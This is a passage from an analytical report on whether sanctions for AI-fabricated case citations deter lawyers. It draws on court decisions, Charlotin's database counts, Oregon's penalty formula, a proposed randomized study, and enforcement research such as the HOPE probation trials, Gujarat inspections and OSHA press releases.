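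Several states have adopted or proposed their own rules without waiting for a federal one. The Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026 to require that filings verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the State Bar of California has proposed a duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing must represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

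California's proposal concerns what the lawyer did, while Texas's concerns whether the result was true. A lawyer who carefully checked 40 citations and missed one fake would arguably have met a duty to verify, but would have made a false representation under the Texas wording. Whether Texas judges would penalize that lawyer depends on how they treat honest mistakes, the question that divides the federal courts.

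In *Rules Suggestion*, Barksdale (2026), a federal judge in Florida, asked the federal rules committee on 29 May to add a certification like Florida's to Rule 11. She wanted to prevent more orders from individual judges who saw a gap in the rule. The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* reports that the committee was due to consider the idea in October, and that her own district already had an order requiring litigants to include a certification in their filings. The law firm Baker Botts found no such orders in the Eastern District of Virginia, though it told lawyers there to expect sanctions for citing nonexistent cases.

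A lawyer who works in several courts may therefore have to sign different promises about the same check. A uniform federal certification would simplify this and make it harder to claim ignorance, but it would not determine the penalty for breaking the promise. Unless the committee also changed the test for cases that judges raise themselves, a New York lawyer could still argue that the mistake was honest.

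Making a rule more specific can also leave gaps. Charlotin's database listed 2,203 matters when Demir used it, and in 933 of them (42%) someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support. A rule that required lawyers only to confirm that cases exist would not cover those errors. Feldman and Lifshitz (2011) argue more generally that legal uncertainty can have advantages. One advantage of "reasonable inquiry" is that judges can apply it to kinds of error nobody foresaw.

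### The argument for leniency towards honest mistakes

The retired judge Ralph Artigliere and the law professor William Hamilton, writing for EDRM, think *Johnson v. Dunn* went too far. The lawyers admitted the errors and apologised, and the lawyer who had used ChatGPT asked to take sole responsibility. Their firm then reviewed 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabricated ones. The motions concerned routine requests for evidence and did not misstate the underlying law, so the opponent lost little beyond the time spent exposing the fakes.

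Artigliere and Hamilton compare the case with two others from 2025. In *In re Martin*, a bankruptcy lawyer who withdrew a brief with invented authorities had to pay $5,500, and he and a senior partner had to attend training. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the lawyers corrected two citations that the judge had questioned but left other errors in place. The judge made their two firms pay $31,000 in fees and costs, but did not penalize or name the individual lawyers, because he accepted their apologies as sincere.

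Critics of career-damaging penalties for careless lawyers make three main arguments. They say that failing to check citations does not prove malice, even though checking is easy, that harsh penalties could scare lawyers away from useful tools, and that known cases are few compared with the millions of documents lawyers file each year. They also quote a federal judge in Texas who compares missing an AI error to missing a first-year lawyer's mistake and thinks many judges have overreacted.

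The small number of known cases is weak support for leniency, because nobody knows how many fakes go unnoticed. The lack of harm in *Johnson* also does not show that the lawyers took a small risk, because the opponent happened to find the fakes before the judge relied on them. The *Lacey* judge admitted that the invented cases had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he tried to look them up. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case that Rodriguez recounts, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on nonexistent cases, and a trial judge signed it.

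The argument about malice is stronger, but it supports a lighter penalty for carelessness, not an exemption. Artigliere and Hamilton accept this, since they would still have judges order careless lawyers to pay fees or take training. Their position fits Rodriguez's objective test, because a judge can find a lawyer careless without treating them as dishonest. The disagreement is over how severe the penalty for an honest mistake should be, and the *Johnson* judge believed that a milder penalty would not deter others.

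A severe penalty for a lawyer who never suspected that a tool could invent cases might still teach others about the risk, but a modest one with enough publicity could do the same. Heavier penalties are more useful against lawyers who know the risk and take it to save time. Both kinds of lawyer have reason to apologize, so an apology doesn't help judges much in telling them apart. Evidence such as earlier training or a firm's written policy may be a better guide. By that standard, the lawyer who used ChatGPT in *Johnson* looks worse than his colleagues, because he broke his firm's policy.

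### Does unequal treatment make people comply less?

Lawyers who compare these cases have reason to feel that courts treat them unequally. In *Lacey* the judge kept the lawyers' names out of his order, while the lawyers in *Johnson* had to give their clients a copy of the order against them. Judges have also withdrawn their own decisions after finding errors, some linked to unauthorised use of AI by staff. Artigliere and Hamilton note that other judges generally don't treat those mistakes as bad faith.

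Tyler's research suggests that this could matter, since people are more willing to obey authorities they see as consistent and neutral. The legal scholar Janice Nadler tested whether a sense of injustice about one law makes people readier to break others, in one experiment on willingness to comply and another on the behaviour of mock jurors. She found that anger at an unjust law could make people readier to disregard unrelated laws, such as those on traffic, petty theft and copyright. If lawyers react in the same way, harsh or erratic penalties for AI errors could weaken their respect for other court rules.

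Applying Nadler's findings to lawyers is a stretch. Her participants reacted to laws or outcomes that seemed unjust, whereas few lawyers think it unjust to have to cite real cases. They object to the penalty, and a lawyer can resent a colleague's punishment while agreeing that the colleague should have checked. Even a lawyer who doesn't respect the court has reason to check citations, because a fake one can lose a client's case.

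Lenient penalties could also seem unfair. A lawyer who spends three hours checking each brief may resent a competitor who skips the checks, bills for more cases and receives only a warning. Heavier penalties would reduce that lawyer's resentment but increase it among those who think judges already overreact. More equal penalties might satisfy both if they agreed on the right level.

Waubert de Puiseau, Glöckner and Towfigh (2019), in *Integrating theories of law obedience*, compared legitimacy with deterrence as predictors of whether people obey the law. They studied six kinds of minor crime, first with 84 students and then with 412 members of the public. The chance of detection, the expected fine, self-control, and how legitimate people thought the law was each helped to predict obedience. Their effects mostly added together, so legitimacy mattered about as much when the expected fine was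 high as when it was low.

This counts against explaining obedience by fairness alone, because the chance of detection and the fine still mattered among people who saw the law as equally legitimate. It also counts against the basic model of deterrence, which leaves out legitimacy. But people who see the law as legitimate may be more cautious or more attached to rules in general, so the link does not prove that greater consistency would improve compliance. The study did not include professionals, whose licences and reputations may give them much stronger reasons to obey than a fine for a minor crime would.

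## Whether penalties have made lawyers more careful

Penalties deter lawyers if fewer filings contain fabricated citations than would have without the penalties. Nobody can observe that difference directly, so judges and journalists look at the number of fabricated-citation cases that end in a decision, which has risen steeply since the *Mata* fine in June 2023.

### The rise in recorded cases

Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions from around the world on 29 December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it listed 2,203 matters, and Demir reports that 1,264 of those were from 2026. These totals include cases of people who represented themselves. For lawyers in the United States, Vaquill counted four entries from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361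 from 2026 up to 12 October. At that pace, the 2026 count will reach about 460, more than twice the 2025 figure.

The count for a given year keeps growing after the year ends. By Demir's figures, 939 matters are from before 2026, about 230 more than the database held at the end of December 2025. Charlotin must have added those older decisions later, so the 2026 count is probably too low as well.

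The worldwide total has stopped accelerating, though. It rose from 712 to 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and to 2,184 by 10 October, growing by about five entries a day in both periods. In December, Charlotin had told Bloomberg Government that he was adding five or six a day, up from two or three in September. If people used AI for more filings as 2026 went on, a steady flow of new entries could mean that errors were becoming rarer per filing. It could also mean that Charlotin cannot process many more than five decisions a day, as he said the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

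### Judges who think fines have failed

Some judges have treated the continuing cases as proof that earlier penalties were too light. A February 2025 federal decision in Indiana, quoted in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), held that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Vaquill counts only 18 US entries about lawyers from 2023 and 2024 in the database, so the judge had little evidence on whether lighter penalties deter lawyers.

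In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama wrote that time was showing, "quickly and loudly", that reprimands and modest fines do not deter. After listing earlier fines, she added that if fines and public embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". The Sixth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Whiting*.

A list of cases can't support that conclusion, because it includes only lawyers the threat of penalties didn't deter. A lawyer who read about *Mata* and then opened every cited case before filing wouldn't appear in any decision. The judge could have compiled the same list whether earlier fines had stopped nine in ten careless lawyers or none.

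The judge had better evidence about the lawyers in front of her. In June 2023 their firm had emailed all its lawyers to warn that AI output can look perfectly researched but be wholly inaccurate. The partner who used ChatGPT in May 2025 admitted he knew the firm restricted such tools. She thought all three lawyers must have known that they risked embarrassment and harsh consequences, but that risk did not deter the partner, at least. She also noted that a fine has little effect when the client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer, as the Alabama authorities had done.

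Penalties grew along with the number of cases. Bloomberg Government reports that a New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000 in April 2025. By December, a federal court in Oregon had fined a lawyer $15,500, and an Illinois firm and one of its partners owed their opponents $59,500. Judges probably raised the penalties because they kept seeing new cases, rather than the heavier penalties causing more fabrications. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention, but these trends can't show whether she is right.

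### The missing denominator

The number of recorded cases depends on how many AI-assisted filings people make, how many of those contain a fabrication, and how many fabrications end in a decision that Charlotin finds. The hypothetical figures below show three ways that number could double from one year to the next.

| | First year | Second year: AI use quadruples, lawyers more careful | Second year: AI use and detection double, lawyers more careful | Second year: AI use doubles, lawyers no more careful |
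|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Share with a fabrication | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Filings with a fabrication | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of those that reach the database | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If AI use quadrupled and lawyers made half as many errors per AI-assisted filing, courts would still receive twice as many fabrications. The problem would be getting worse, but a judge would be wrong to conclude from this that penalties had done nothing. The lower error rate would not prove that penalties worked either, since better tools or wider publicity could have the same effect.

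US lawyer entries in the database are on course to rise about 2.2 times between 2025 and 2026. For the error rate to have halved over that period, the number of AI-assisted filings multiplied by the share of faulty ones that reach the database would need to have risen roughly 4.5 times. In the 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private firms already used generative AI at work, so the number of users cannot quite double. The rest of the increase would have to come from more AI-assisted filings per user and better detection. Such a large increase is possible, because many lawyers who used AI at work in 2025 may not yet have used it to write briefs.

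Detection has probably improved. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers have learned they can ask for payment for time spent on fake citations, so they now have a financial reason to look for them. Fee awards may therefore make lawyers more careful while also increasing the number of recorded cases.

The AI tools have changed too. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked the more than 8,000 case citations they produced. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The share fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from 2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If each citation has the same independent chance of being fake, an unchecked brief with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one fake with the 2024 model and a 49% chance with GPT-5.1. A lawyer who switched from the 2024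 model to GPT-5.1 and skipped the check as often as before could therefore have filed about four times as many defective briefs. Newer models also put more citations in each document.

The delay between a filing and a decision also makes it harder to tell whether penalties have changed lawyers' behaviour. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reproduces *Doiban*, an Oregon decision from March 2026 about a brief filed in November 2024. Such a case counts towards the 2026 total, but it cannot show how lawyers responded to events in 2025.

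Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves avoids some of these difficulties. Self-represented people have no licence to lose and usually receive lighter penalties, but they face the same judges and use many of the same tools. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, downloaded the US entries on 9 October 2025 and found 114 cases involving lawyers and 160 involving self-represented people. A year later Vaquill counted 587 and 885, so lawyers' cases had multiplied by 5.1 and self-represented people's by 5.5. If that year's heavier penalties had made lawyers much more careful, we would expect a wider gap between the two growth rates. But lawyers may have taken up AI faster than the public did, which would hide an improvement, and Pfefferkorn and Vaquill classified a few cases differently.

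### Oregon after its formula

Oregon looks like a natural place to test whether a consistent penalty deters. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025), published on 3 December, the state's Court of Appeals set penalties of $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. On 29 April 2026, Chief Judge Erin Lagesen, who had written the *Ringo* opinion, warned in a public message of "a rapidly escalating number of filings" with fabricated authority from "lawyers and self-represented litigants alike". The Oregon Supreme Court quoted her when it issued its own first penalties for such filings. It did so in early June, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

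Fabrications evidently rose despite the formula, though they might have risen faster without it. The court's *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* links the increase to the wider use of generative AI. Neither the Supreme Court's statement nor Salem Reporter's *AI-generated erroneous court filings are ‘rapidly escalating,’ Oregon appeals judge warns* gives monthly figures, so the size of the increase is unclear. Martinez and Frost (2026) report in *AI fabrications in legal filings grow in Oregon, US* that in May the Oregon State Bar's general counsel put the number of identified filings in the state at about five. With numbers that small, a few extra cases could look like a surge.

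The decisions that followed *Ringo* are weak evidence of whether penalties have made lawyers more careful, because they mostly concern older briefs. The *Doiban* brief was more than a year old when the court published its formula. In the Oregon Court of Appeals' *Powell v. Employment Dept* (2026), an opposing lawyer pointed out the fabrications at a hearing, and the court then asked for an explanation and ruled on 11 February, so the briefs almost certainly date from before December. In the same court's *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the opponent had already answered the defective brief when the court struck it on 5 January, so whoever wrote it had probably not seen the formula.

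The court also did not apply the formula strictly in those cases. It capped the *Doiban* penalty at $10,000, below the $16,500 the formula would have required, partly because the lawyer had answered the court before *Ringo* came out. In *Williams* it ordered $8,044.25 in legal fees instead. A lawyer who followed these rulings would have learned that a penalty was likely but could not have calculated it in advance.

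Over the same months, the federal court in Oregon issued the two *Couvrette* orders, in December 2025 and March 2026, which together came to more than $110,000. If Oregon lawyers did become more careful, the size of that penalty could explain it as well as the state's formula could. The publicity may also have prompted judges and opponents to check more citations, which would have made fabrications look more common.

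The chief judge has told judges and staff to record the time they spend on fabricated authority, according to Salem Reporter. These records will measure the burden on the court, but they won't measure how often lawyers are careless unless the court also counts the filings that turn out to be sound.

### Who gets caught, and what they say

Solo lawyers made up half of the 129 law firms and government offices behind Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. They have no colleague to catch a mistake and no employer to warn them or take them off a case. Plaintiffs' lawyers accounted for 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers for 31%.

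Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, with 12 cases between them. One of them, an Illinois family lawyer, was responsible for four within 30 days. According to a footnote in *Ringo*, an Illinois appeals court had imposed a $1,000 penalty on him that it expected to "help deter other attorneys". The four cases came so close together that he had probably filed most of the briefs before the first penalty, so they are poor evidence on whether a penalty deters the person who receives it.

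404 Media pulled court records from dozens of cases to learn why lawyers had filed fabricated material. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants. An Indiana lawyer said he had only three days to file. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free had hired a paralegal to help draft the brief. A New York lawyer said her husband's recent death had affected her work. In a dozen of the explanations 404 Media published, nobody mentions weighing a possible penalty against the time a check would take.

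That silence proves little, because the lawyers were mostly writing to the judge deciding their penalty. A lawyer who had thought a fake would probably go unnoticed could not say so without admitting bad faith. Ars Technica reviewed 23 such cases, and an excerpt in beSpacific's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* describes common excuses from lawyers hoping to avoid the most severe sanctions.

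A Hawaii lawyer who had paid a $100 fine over a brief that a hired colleague drafted came closest to describing a calculation of risk. The lawyer told a reporter that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it is a problem only if they get caught. The lawyer complained more about the news coverage, which was bad for business, than about the fine. This fits Nagin's view that exposure can harm offenders more than the formal punishment does.

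Other lawyers seem not to have known there was a risk to weigh. A California lawyer fined $10,000 in September 2025, more than two years after *Mata*, said he had not known that generative AI often invents legal sources. A self-represented man gave the same explanation in April 2026, according to the Oregon Supreme Court's *Order Striking Respondent's Response to Petition for Review* (2026). To make sure lawyers know, Pfefferkorn suggests that every court could require every lawyer to declare that they understand that the tools make mistakes, though she expects some to sign and then file fabrications anyway.

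Some people check their citations, but with unreliable tools. A Louisiana lawyer said she had mistakenly verified hers with an AI-assisted version of Westlaw. The *Doiban* lawyer reported that Google's AI search describes many of his invented cases as real when asked about them. Two people told the Oregon Supreme Court that they regretted their fabrications, then filed more within 12 hours. They said they had relied partly on Google Scholar for their review. Penalties might well have made such people more careful, but the database would count them the same as people who checked nothing.

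The basic deterrence model best fits lawyers who know the risk and are short of time. The Oregon bar's counsel told OPB that many lawyers use AI despite the risks because it makes them more efficient, and Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers blamed unchecked citations on a lack of time. Nobody knows what share of the total such lawyers make up.

The lawyer in *Doiban* also left the fake citations uncorrected for months after learning about them. His opponent emailed him about them in April 2025 and mentioned them again in a footnote to the answering brief, but he did not correct them until a judge questioned him in person seven months later. Ignorance that AI can invent citations cannot explain the delay. He may have hoped the judges would overlook the footnote, or feared that a correction would bring its own penalty.

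### A study that could settle the question

Courts keep the documents that people file, so researchers could take a random sample and check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. This would give the share of filings that contain errors, a figure that is now missing. Researchers could also do this for past years and date each error by when the lawyer filed the brief.

Checking filings for fabrications is feasible but slow. The review that followed *Johnson* took a team of 28 lawyers from an outside firm and found no further fabrications in 330 filings. It is one of the few published results that include the number of filings checked, but the true rate of fabrication could still be nearly 1%, and nobody knows how many of those filings involved AI.

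A useful study would need a larger sample. If 2% of filings contained a fabrication and a new penalty scale cut that to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 filings from before the change and 2,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if fabrications clustered in a few firms.

AI tools could do part of the work. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested, which used GPT-5 to search legal databases, caught 84.4% of the errors in their test excerpts. Judging by its overall score, about six in ten of its alarms were false. Roughly a quarter of the test citations were wrong. Real briefs would contain far fewer errors, so a higher share of alarms would be false. But the system reliably spotted nonexistent cases. Researchers could use it as a first filter and have a person confirm each alarm.

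To separate the effect of penalties from the effect of growing AI use, several courts could adopt the same penalty scale but draw lots for when each one starts. Suppose 20 courts took part and five started every six months. Until the last group started, researchers could compare the courts using the scale with those still waiting. New models, national news and the spread of AI would affect both groups, so a growing gap between their error rates would probably come from the scale. Researchers would not need to know which briefs involved AI. If the scale led some lawyers to stop using AI altogether, that would also reduce fabrications, and researchers could survey lawyers to find out how often it happened.

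To test the effect of consistency alone, researchers would have to keep the average penalty the same, since a court that adopts a scale might also start imposing heavier penalties, which could themselves reduce errors. If lawyers in a court had paid $3,000 on average for a discovered fabrication, counting those who paid nothing, the scale should also average $3,000. Researchers would also have to account for consequences outside the courtroom. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge gave a former federal prosecutor only a public reprimand because of the professional consequences he had already suffered, but a table of fines would record that as one of the mildest outcomes.

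Lawyers might take more care simply because they expected researchers to check their briefs. Researchers could keep the checks secret, or announce them in half the courts that have a penalty scale and half of those that don't. Announcing them this way would show whether a higher chance of being caught matters more than a predictable penalty, the comparison that most interests criminologists. Keeping the checks secret would be difficult, because a researcher who found a fake case in a pending dispute could hardly let a judge rely on it. Reporting every fake case found, in every court, would at least affect all the groups equally.

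The hardest problem is that lawyers in courts still waiting for the scale may hear about it through the news or their work in other courts, and become more careful too. The study would then underestimate the scale's effect. Focusing on lawyers who file in only one court would reduce this problem.

A smaller study could start with existing records in Oregon. Researchers could look for fake citations in a sample of lawyers' appeal briefs from the year before *Ringo* and the year after, then do the same in a neighbouring state that had no formula. They could also measure how many lawyers correct a fake citation within, say, two weeks of an opponent's warning. By then the lawyer knows about the error, so a slow response can't be due to misplaced trust in the tool.

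## Tests of more consistent enforcement in other fields

Researchers have tested changes in enforcement on probationers, factories, employers and doctors. None of the studies involved checking AI output, so the relevance of each depends partly on how closely the conduct it examined resembles a lawyer's decision to skip that check.

### Short, certain jail terms in Hawaii

Probation lets a convicted person stay out of prison on conditions such as passing drug tests and keeping appointments. In Honolulu, probation officers used to answer most violations with a warning. Asking a judge to revoke probation took about four hours of preparation, so officers waited until a probationer had a long string of violations, and the judge might then impose years in prison. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, explain that people kept breaking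 the rules because few violations led to a penalty, and that officers could not report all the violators because there were so many.

The same problem could arise when courts deal with fabricated citations. A judge who must order an explanation, hold a hearing and write an opinion before imposing a fine has a reason to let small cases go with a warning. Lawyers who read about the warnings then have less reason to check their citations.

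In 2004 Judge Steven Alm started a programme called HOPE with 35 probationers whom officers thought likely to fail. He warned them in open court that every violation would mean jail. Each weekday morning they phoned a hotline to learn whether they had a drug test that day. At first they were tested about six times a month. Officers arrested anyone who failed a test. A judge usually held a hearing within 72 hours and sent the person to jail for a few days, then back to probation.

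The light penalty made it practical to punish every violation. The judge was deciding on a few days in jail for one recent lapse, so the officer could fill in a two-page form instead of writing a long report, and the hearing took about seven minutes.

In October 2007 researchers randomly assigned 330 high-risk probationers to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation. Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE* reports that after a year, HOPE probationers had failed 13% of their drug tests, compared with 46% for those on ordinary probation, and missed 9% of their appointments, compared with 23%. Police had arrested 21% of the HOPE group for a new crime, compared with 47% of the other group.

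For a first violation, one Honolulu judge imposed jail stays averaging six weeks, while the other judges averaged about one week. Longer stays did not produce fewer violations, and after the researchers told the judges this, their sentences became more similar and shorter on average. This is rare field evidence on penalties that are nearly certain but uneven in size, although it depends heavily on one judge.

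Probationers in jail compared their sentences, and their biggest complaint was the differences between judges. Some blamed racial bias, although the researchers found that sentences varied more by judge than by offender. Most probationers still called the programme fair, and those assigned to different judges did about equally well. If the differences between judges weakened compliance, the effect was too small to notice.

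### The four-county trial

By January 2015, officials in 28 states had set up programmes like Hawaii's HOPE. The US Department of Justice paid for a larger test in four counties, one each in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Between August 2012 and September 2014, researchers randomly assigned 1,504 probationers to HOPE or to ordinary probation. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues found that HOPE did not reduce reoffending (*Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, 2018).

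| | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, first year: new arrest | 21% | 47% |
| Hawaii, first year: probation revoked | 7% | 15% |
| Hawaii, longer follow-up: new charge | 42% | 47% |
| Hawaii, longer follow-up: probation revoked | 13% | 27% |
| Four counties: new arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Four counties: probation revoked | 25% | 22% |

Much of the apparent conflict between the trials comes from comparing Hawaii's first year with the later four-county trial. In the longer Hawaii follow-up, the gap in new charges had shrunk to five percentage points and was no longer statistically significant, which is close to the four-county result for arrests. The HOPE group in Hawaii still had fewer new charges per person, mostly because of fewer drug charges, and judges revoked its members' probation half as often. There was no such drop in revocations in the four counties.

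Poor delivery does not seem to explain the difference. Hawken and Kleiman had warned that a less skilful copy might not work as well, but Lattimore and colleagues rated delivery in the four counties as good to excellent. The counties struggled most with holding hearings within three days, though three quarters took place within a week.

Lattimore and colleagues put more weight on the practices HOPE replaced. In two of the counties, judges revoked probation for only 9% and 13% of ordinary probationers, which left little room for improvement. In one, officers could already impose short jail stays without a judge. The study's counts of what happened immediately after each violation show how much HOPE changed in each county.

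| Violations followed directly by jail | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 60% | 11% |
| Massachusetts | 51% | 16% |
| Oregon | 74% | 43% |
| Texas | 50% | 12% |

The HOPE figures are well below 100% partly because some people committed another violation before they reached jail, and Texas counted some missed tests twice. Ordinary probation in Oregon was already fairly strict, so HOPE could add less there. That can't explain the Arkansas result, where a violation became more than five times as likely to lead directly to jail and re-arrests still did not fall significantly.

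Staff may also have mattered, since every probation officer in the Hawaii programme had a master's degree in social work and training in counselling methods. Judge Alm has since said that HOPE always assumed strong rehabilitation work alongside the penalties. Lattimore and colleagues reply that the government's description of the programme did not include this, and that the four counties also assessed probationers' needs and referred them to treatment. *Project HOPE* (2016) notes that a separate randomised trial in Delaware also found no benefit.

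HOPE improved some of the behaviour that officers monitored. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports that 30% of HOPE probationers missed a visit to their officer, compared with 44% of the comparison group, and that 11% failed to pay fees and fines, compared with 18%. The researchers' own drug tests also showed less drug use in the HOPE group.

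Missing an appointment is the closest thing in these trials to skipping a citation check, because both are small omissions that save some trouble and that an official can easily verify. Drug use is a poor comparison because addiction makes it hard to stop even for someone who fears the penalty. The trial therefore gives some support to the idea that a near-certain penalty reduces a specific, easily detected lapse, but none to the idea that the effect spreads to conduct that nobody checks.

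The scale of the penalties also limits the comparison, because probationers risked jail. In the four counties, the HOPE group spent an average of 47 days in jail, compared with 33 for the others, and took more than five times as many drug tests. HOPE therefore raised the chance of detection, the chance of punishment after detection and the total punishment, so neither trial can show what effect consistency would have if the average penalty stayed the same.

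More consistent enforcement might affect lawyers more than it did the probationers. Both groups in the four counties already believed that their officer would discover a violation and have them arrested, so HOPE could raise their perceived risk only so much. Perceived risk could rise much more for a lawyer who thinks that almost nobody gets caught. However, most of the HOPE probationers interviewed said they gave little thought to punishment before breaking a rule, although some became more careful over time. Lawyers who trust their AI tool do not think about punishment either, though a warning about the tool might change that.

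### Choosing which factories to inspect

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required, so its staff decided which plants to visit. A trial there took that choice away from inspectors, much as HOPE took away officers' choice about whether to report a violation.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the regulator to give some plants extra inspections. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, the researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 high-polluting plants for extra inspections, enough to bring each up to the official minimum. Each of the 481 would get a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The regulator could not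 choose which of these plants got the extra visits.

The number of inspections more than doubled, but plants only slightly increased their compliance. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator used its own judgment, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and might inspect those it expected to pollute the most ten times a year.

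Duflo and colleagues then used the trial's data to estimate a model of how the regulator picks its targets. In their simulations, an inspection the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, so better monitoring would reduce pollution further.

The main weakness is that the threefold figure comes from the model. The trial compared plants that got extra random inspections with plants that did not, and no group got the same number of extra inspections chosen by the regulator. The trial did directly measure the slight response to doubling the inspections, which is a reason to doubt that random checks of legal briefs would work on their own.

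Running pollution controls and checking citations are both routine burdens that people can avoid with a good chance of getting away with it. But a plant manager can measure the plant's emissions, whereas a lawyer who hasn't checked the citations doesn't know whether any are fake.

Courts also have much weaker clues than the Gujarat regulator about where to look. Suppose 2% of briefs contain a fabricated citation. Checking 1,000 random briefs would find about 20 that do. Checking 1,000 from a group with a 10% rate would find about 100, but few courts know enough about the lawyers before them to identify such a group. An AI tool that flags suspicious citations might provide the clues. If a court relied only on such clues, lawyers outside the suspect group would have little fear of being checked, so the court might still want to check some briefs at random.

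The Gujarat trial concerned discretion about whom to inspect, so it offers no direct evidence on judges' discretion over penalties for fake citations.

### Unequal fines for similar water pollution

Enforcement of California's water quality laws, studied by Kang and Silveira (2018), bears more directly on penalties. In a later version of the work, they linked every recorded violation from 2000 to 2014 to any fine that followed, concentrating on plants that treat household wastewater. Violations with the same recorded features drew different fines, the pattern critics see in AI cases.

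In their model, a regulator weighs what a plant gains by violating the rules against the harm to others and the cost of enforcement. Plants differ a great deal in what they gain, so even a regulator that cared equally about every plant would punish them differently. A uniform policy would, in the model, make violations more frequent and widen the differences between plants in how often they violate.

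Equal fines can deter less than unequal ones, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose skipping a check saves one lawyer $300 and another $900, and each has a 9% chance of a penalty for skipping it. A $5,000 fine for both has an expected cost of $450, so only the first lawyer checks. Fines of $3,500 and $10,500 have expected costs of $315 and $945, so both check. Someone who didn't know what each lawyer stood to save would call the difference between those fines a disparity.

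The model assumes that regulators use their discretion sensibly and infers their reasons from the fines they chose, but the same unequal fines could partly reflect favouritism or habit. The argument also fits regulators better than judges, because a regulator may deal with the same treatment plant for years and learn what compliance costs it, while a judge may meet a lawyer once and has little idea how much time the lawyer saved.

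Another study of water pollution is relevant to whether first offenders should receive only a warning. Regulators usually treat repeat violators more harshly. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, estimated that under the US Clean Water Act an additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones.

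The main reason is that regulators seldom have to carry out a threat against infrequent violators, although these violators are not especially sensitive to penalties. Suppose a court promises to fine every fabricated citation, and this prevents ten fakes a year in each of two groups of lawyers. If the careful group still files ten a year and the careless group 100, the court must impose ten fines on the first group and 100 on the second to keep its promise. Each fine in the careful group would then prevent ten times as many fakes.

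Most lawyers in the published AI cases appear only once, so a court that reserves fines for repeat offenders gives up most of its general deterrence. The figure of ten comes from industrial polluters, though, and rests on the assumption that imposing sanctions takes significant resources. A fine takes a court less work if the lawyer doesn't contest it. The finding also doesn't show that first and repeat offenders should receive the same fine.

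### Publicity about other people's penalties

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, estimated that one additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the fined plant. They attribute this to the regulator's reputation, because plants that see the fine conclude that the regulator is serious about enforcement.

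Fines for fabricated citations probably have a smaller effect than fines for water pollution. One likely reason is that US water permits generally require plants to measure and report their own discharges, so the regulator already knows about many violations and a plant mainly has to guess whether it will be fined. Lawyers must also guess whether anyone will notice the fake, and they learn less about that from a fine in another lawyer's case. Fines in the pollution study were not random, so part of the fall could be due to something else that changed in a state when its regulator became tougher.

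Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, better separates the effect of publicity from other factors. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, began issuing press releases about employers that broke its rules and were fined at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*. Employers fined slightly more or slightly less than that had probably committed similar violations, but only those above the threshold got a press release. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces in the two cases.

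After an OSHA press release, other employers complied substantially better and their workers had fewer injuries. OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the improvement from one release. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, adds that the releases went to local newspapers and that nearby workplaces improved more than they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them.

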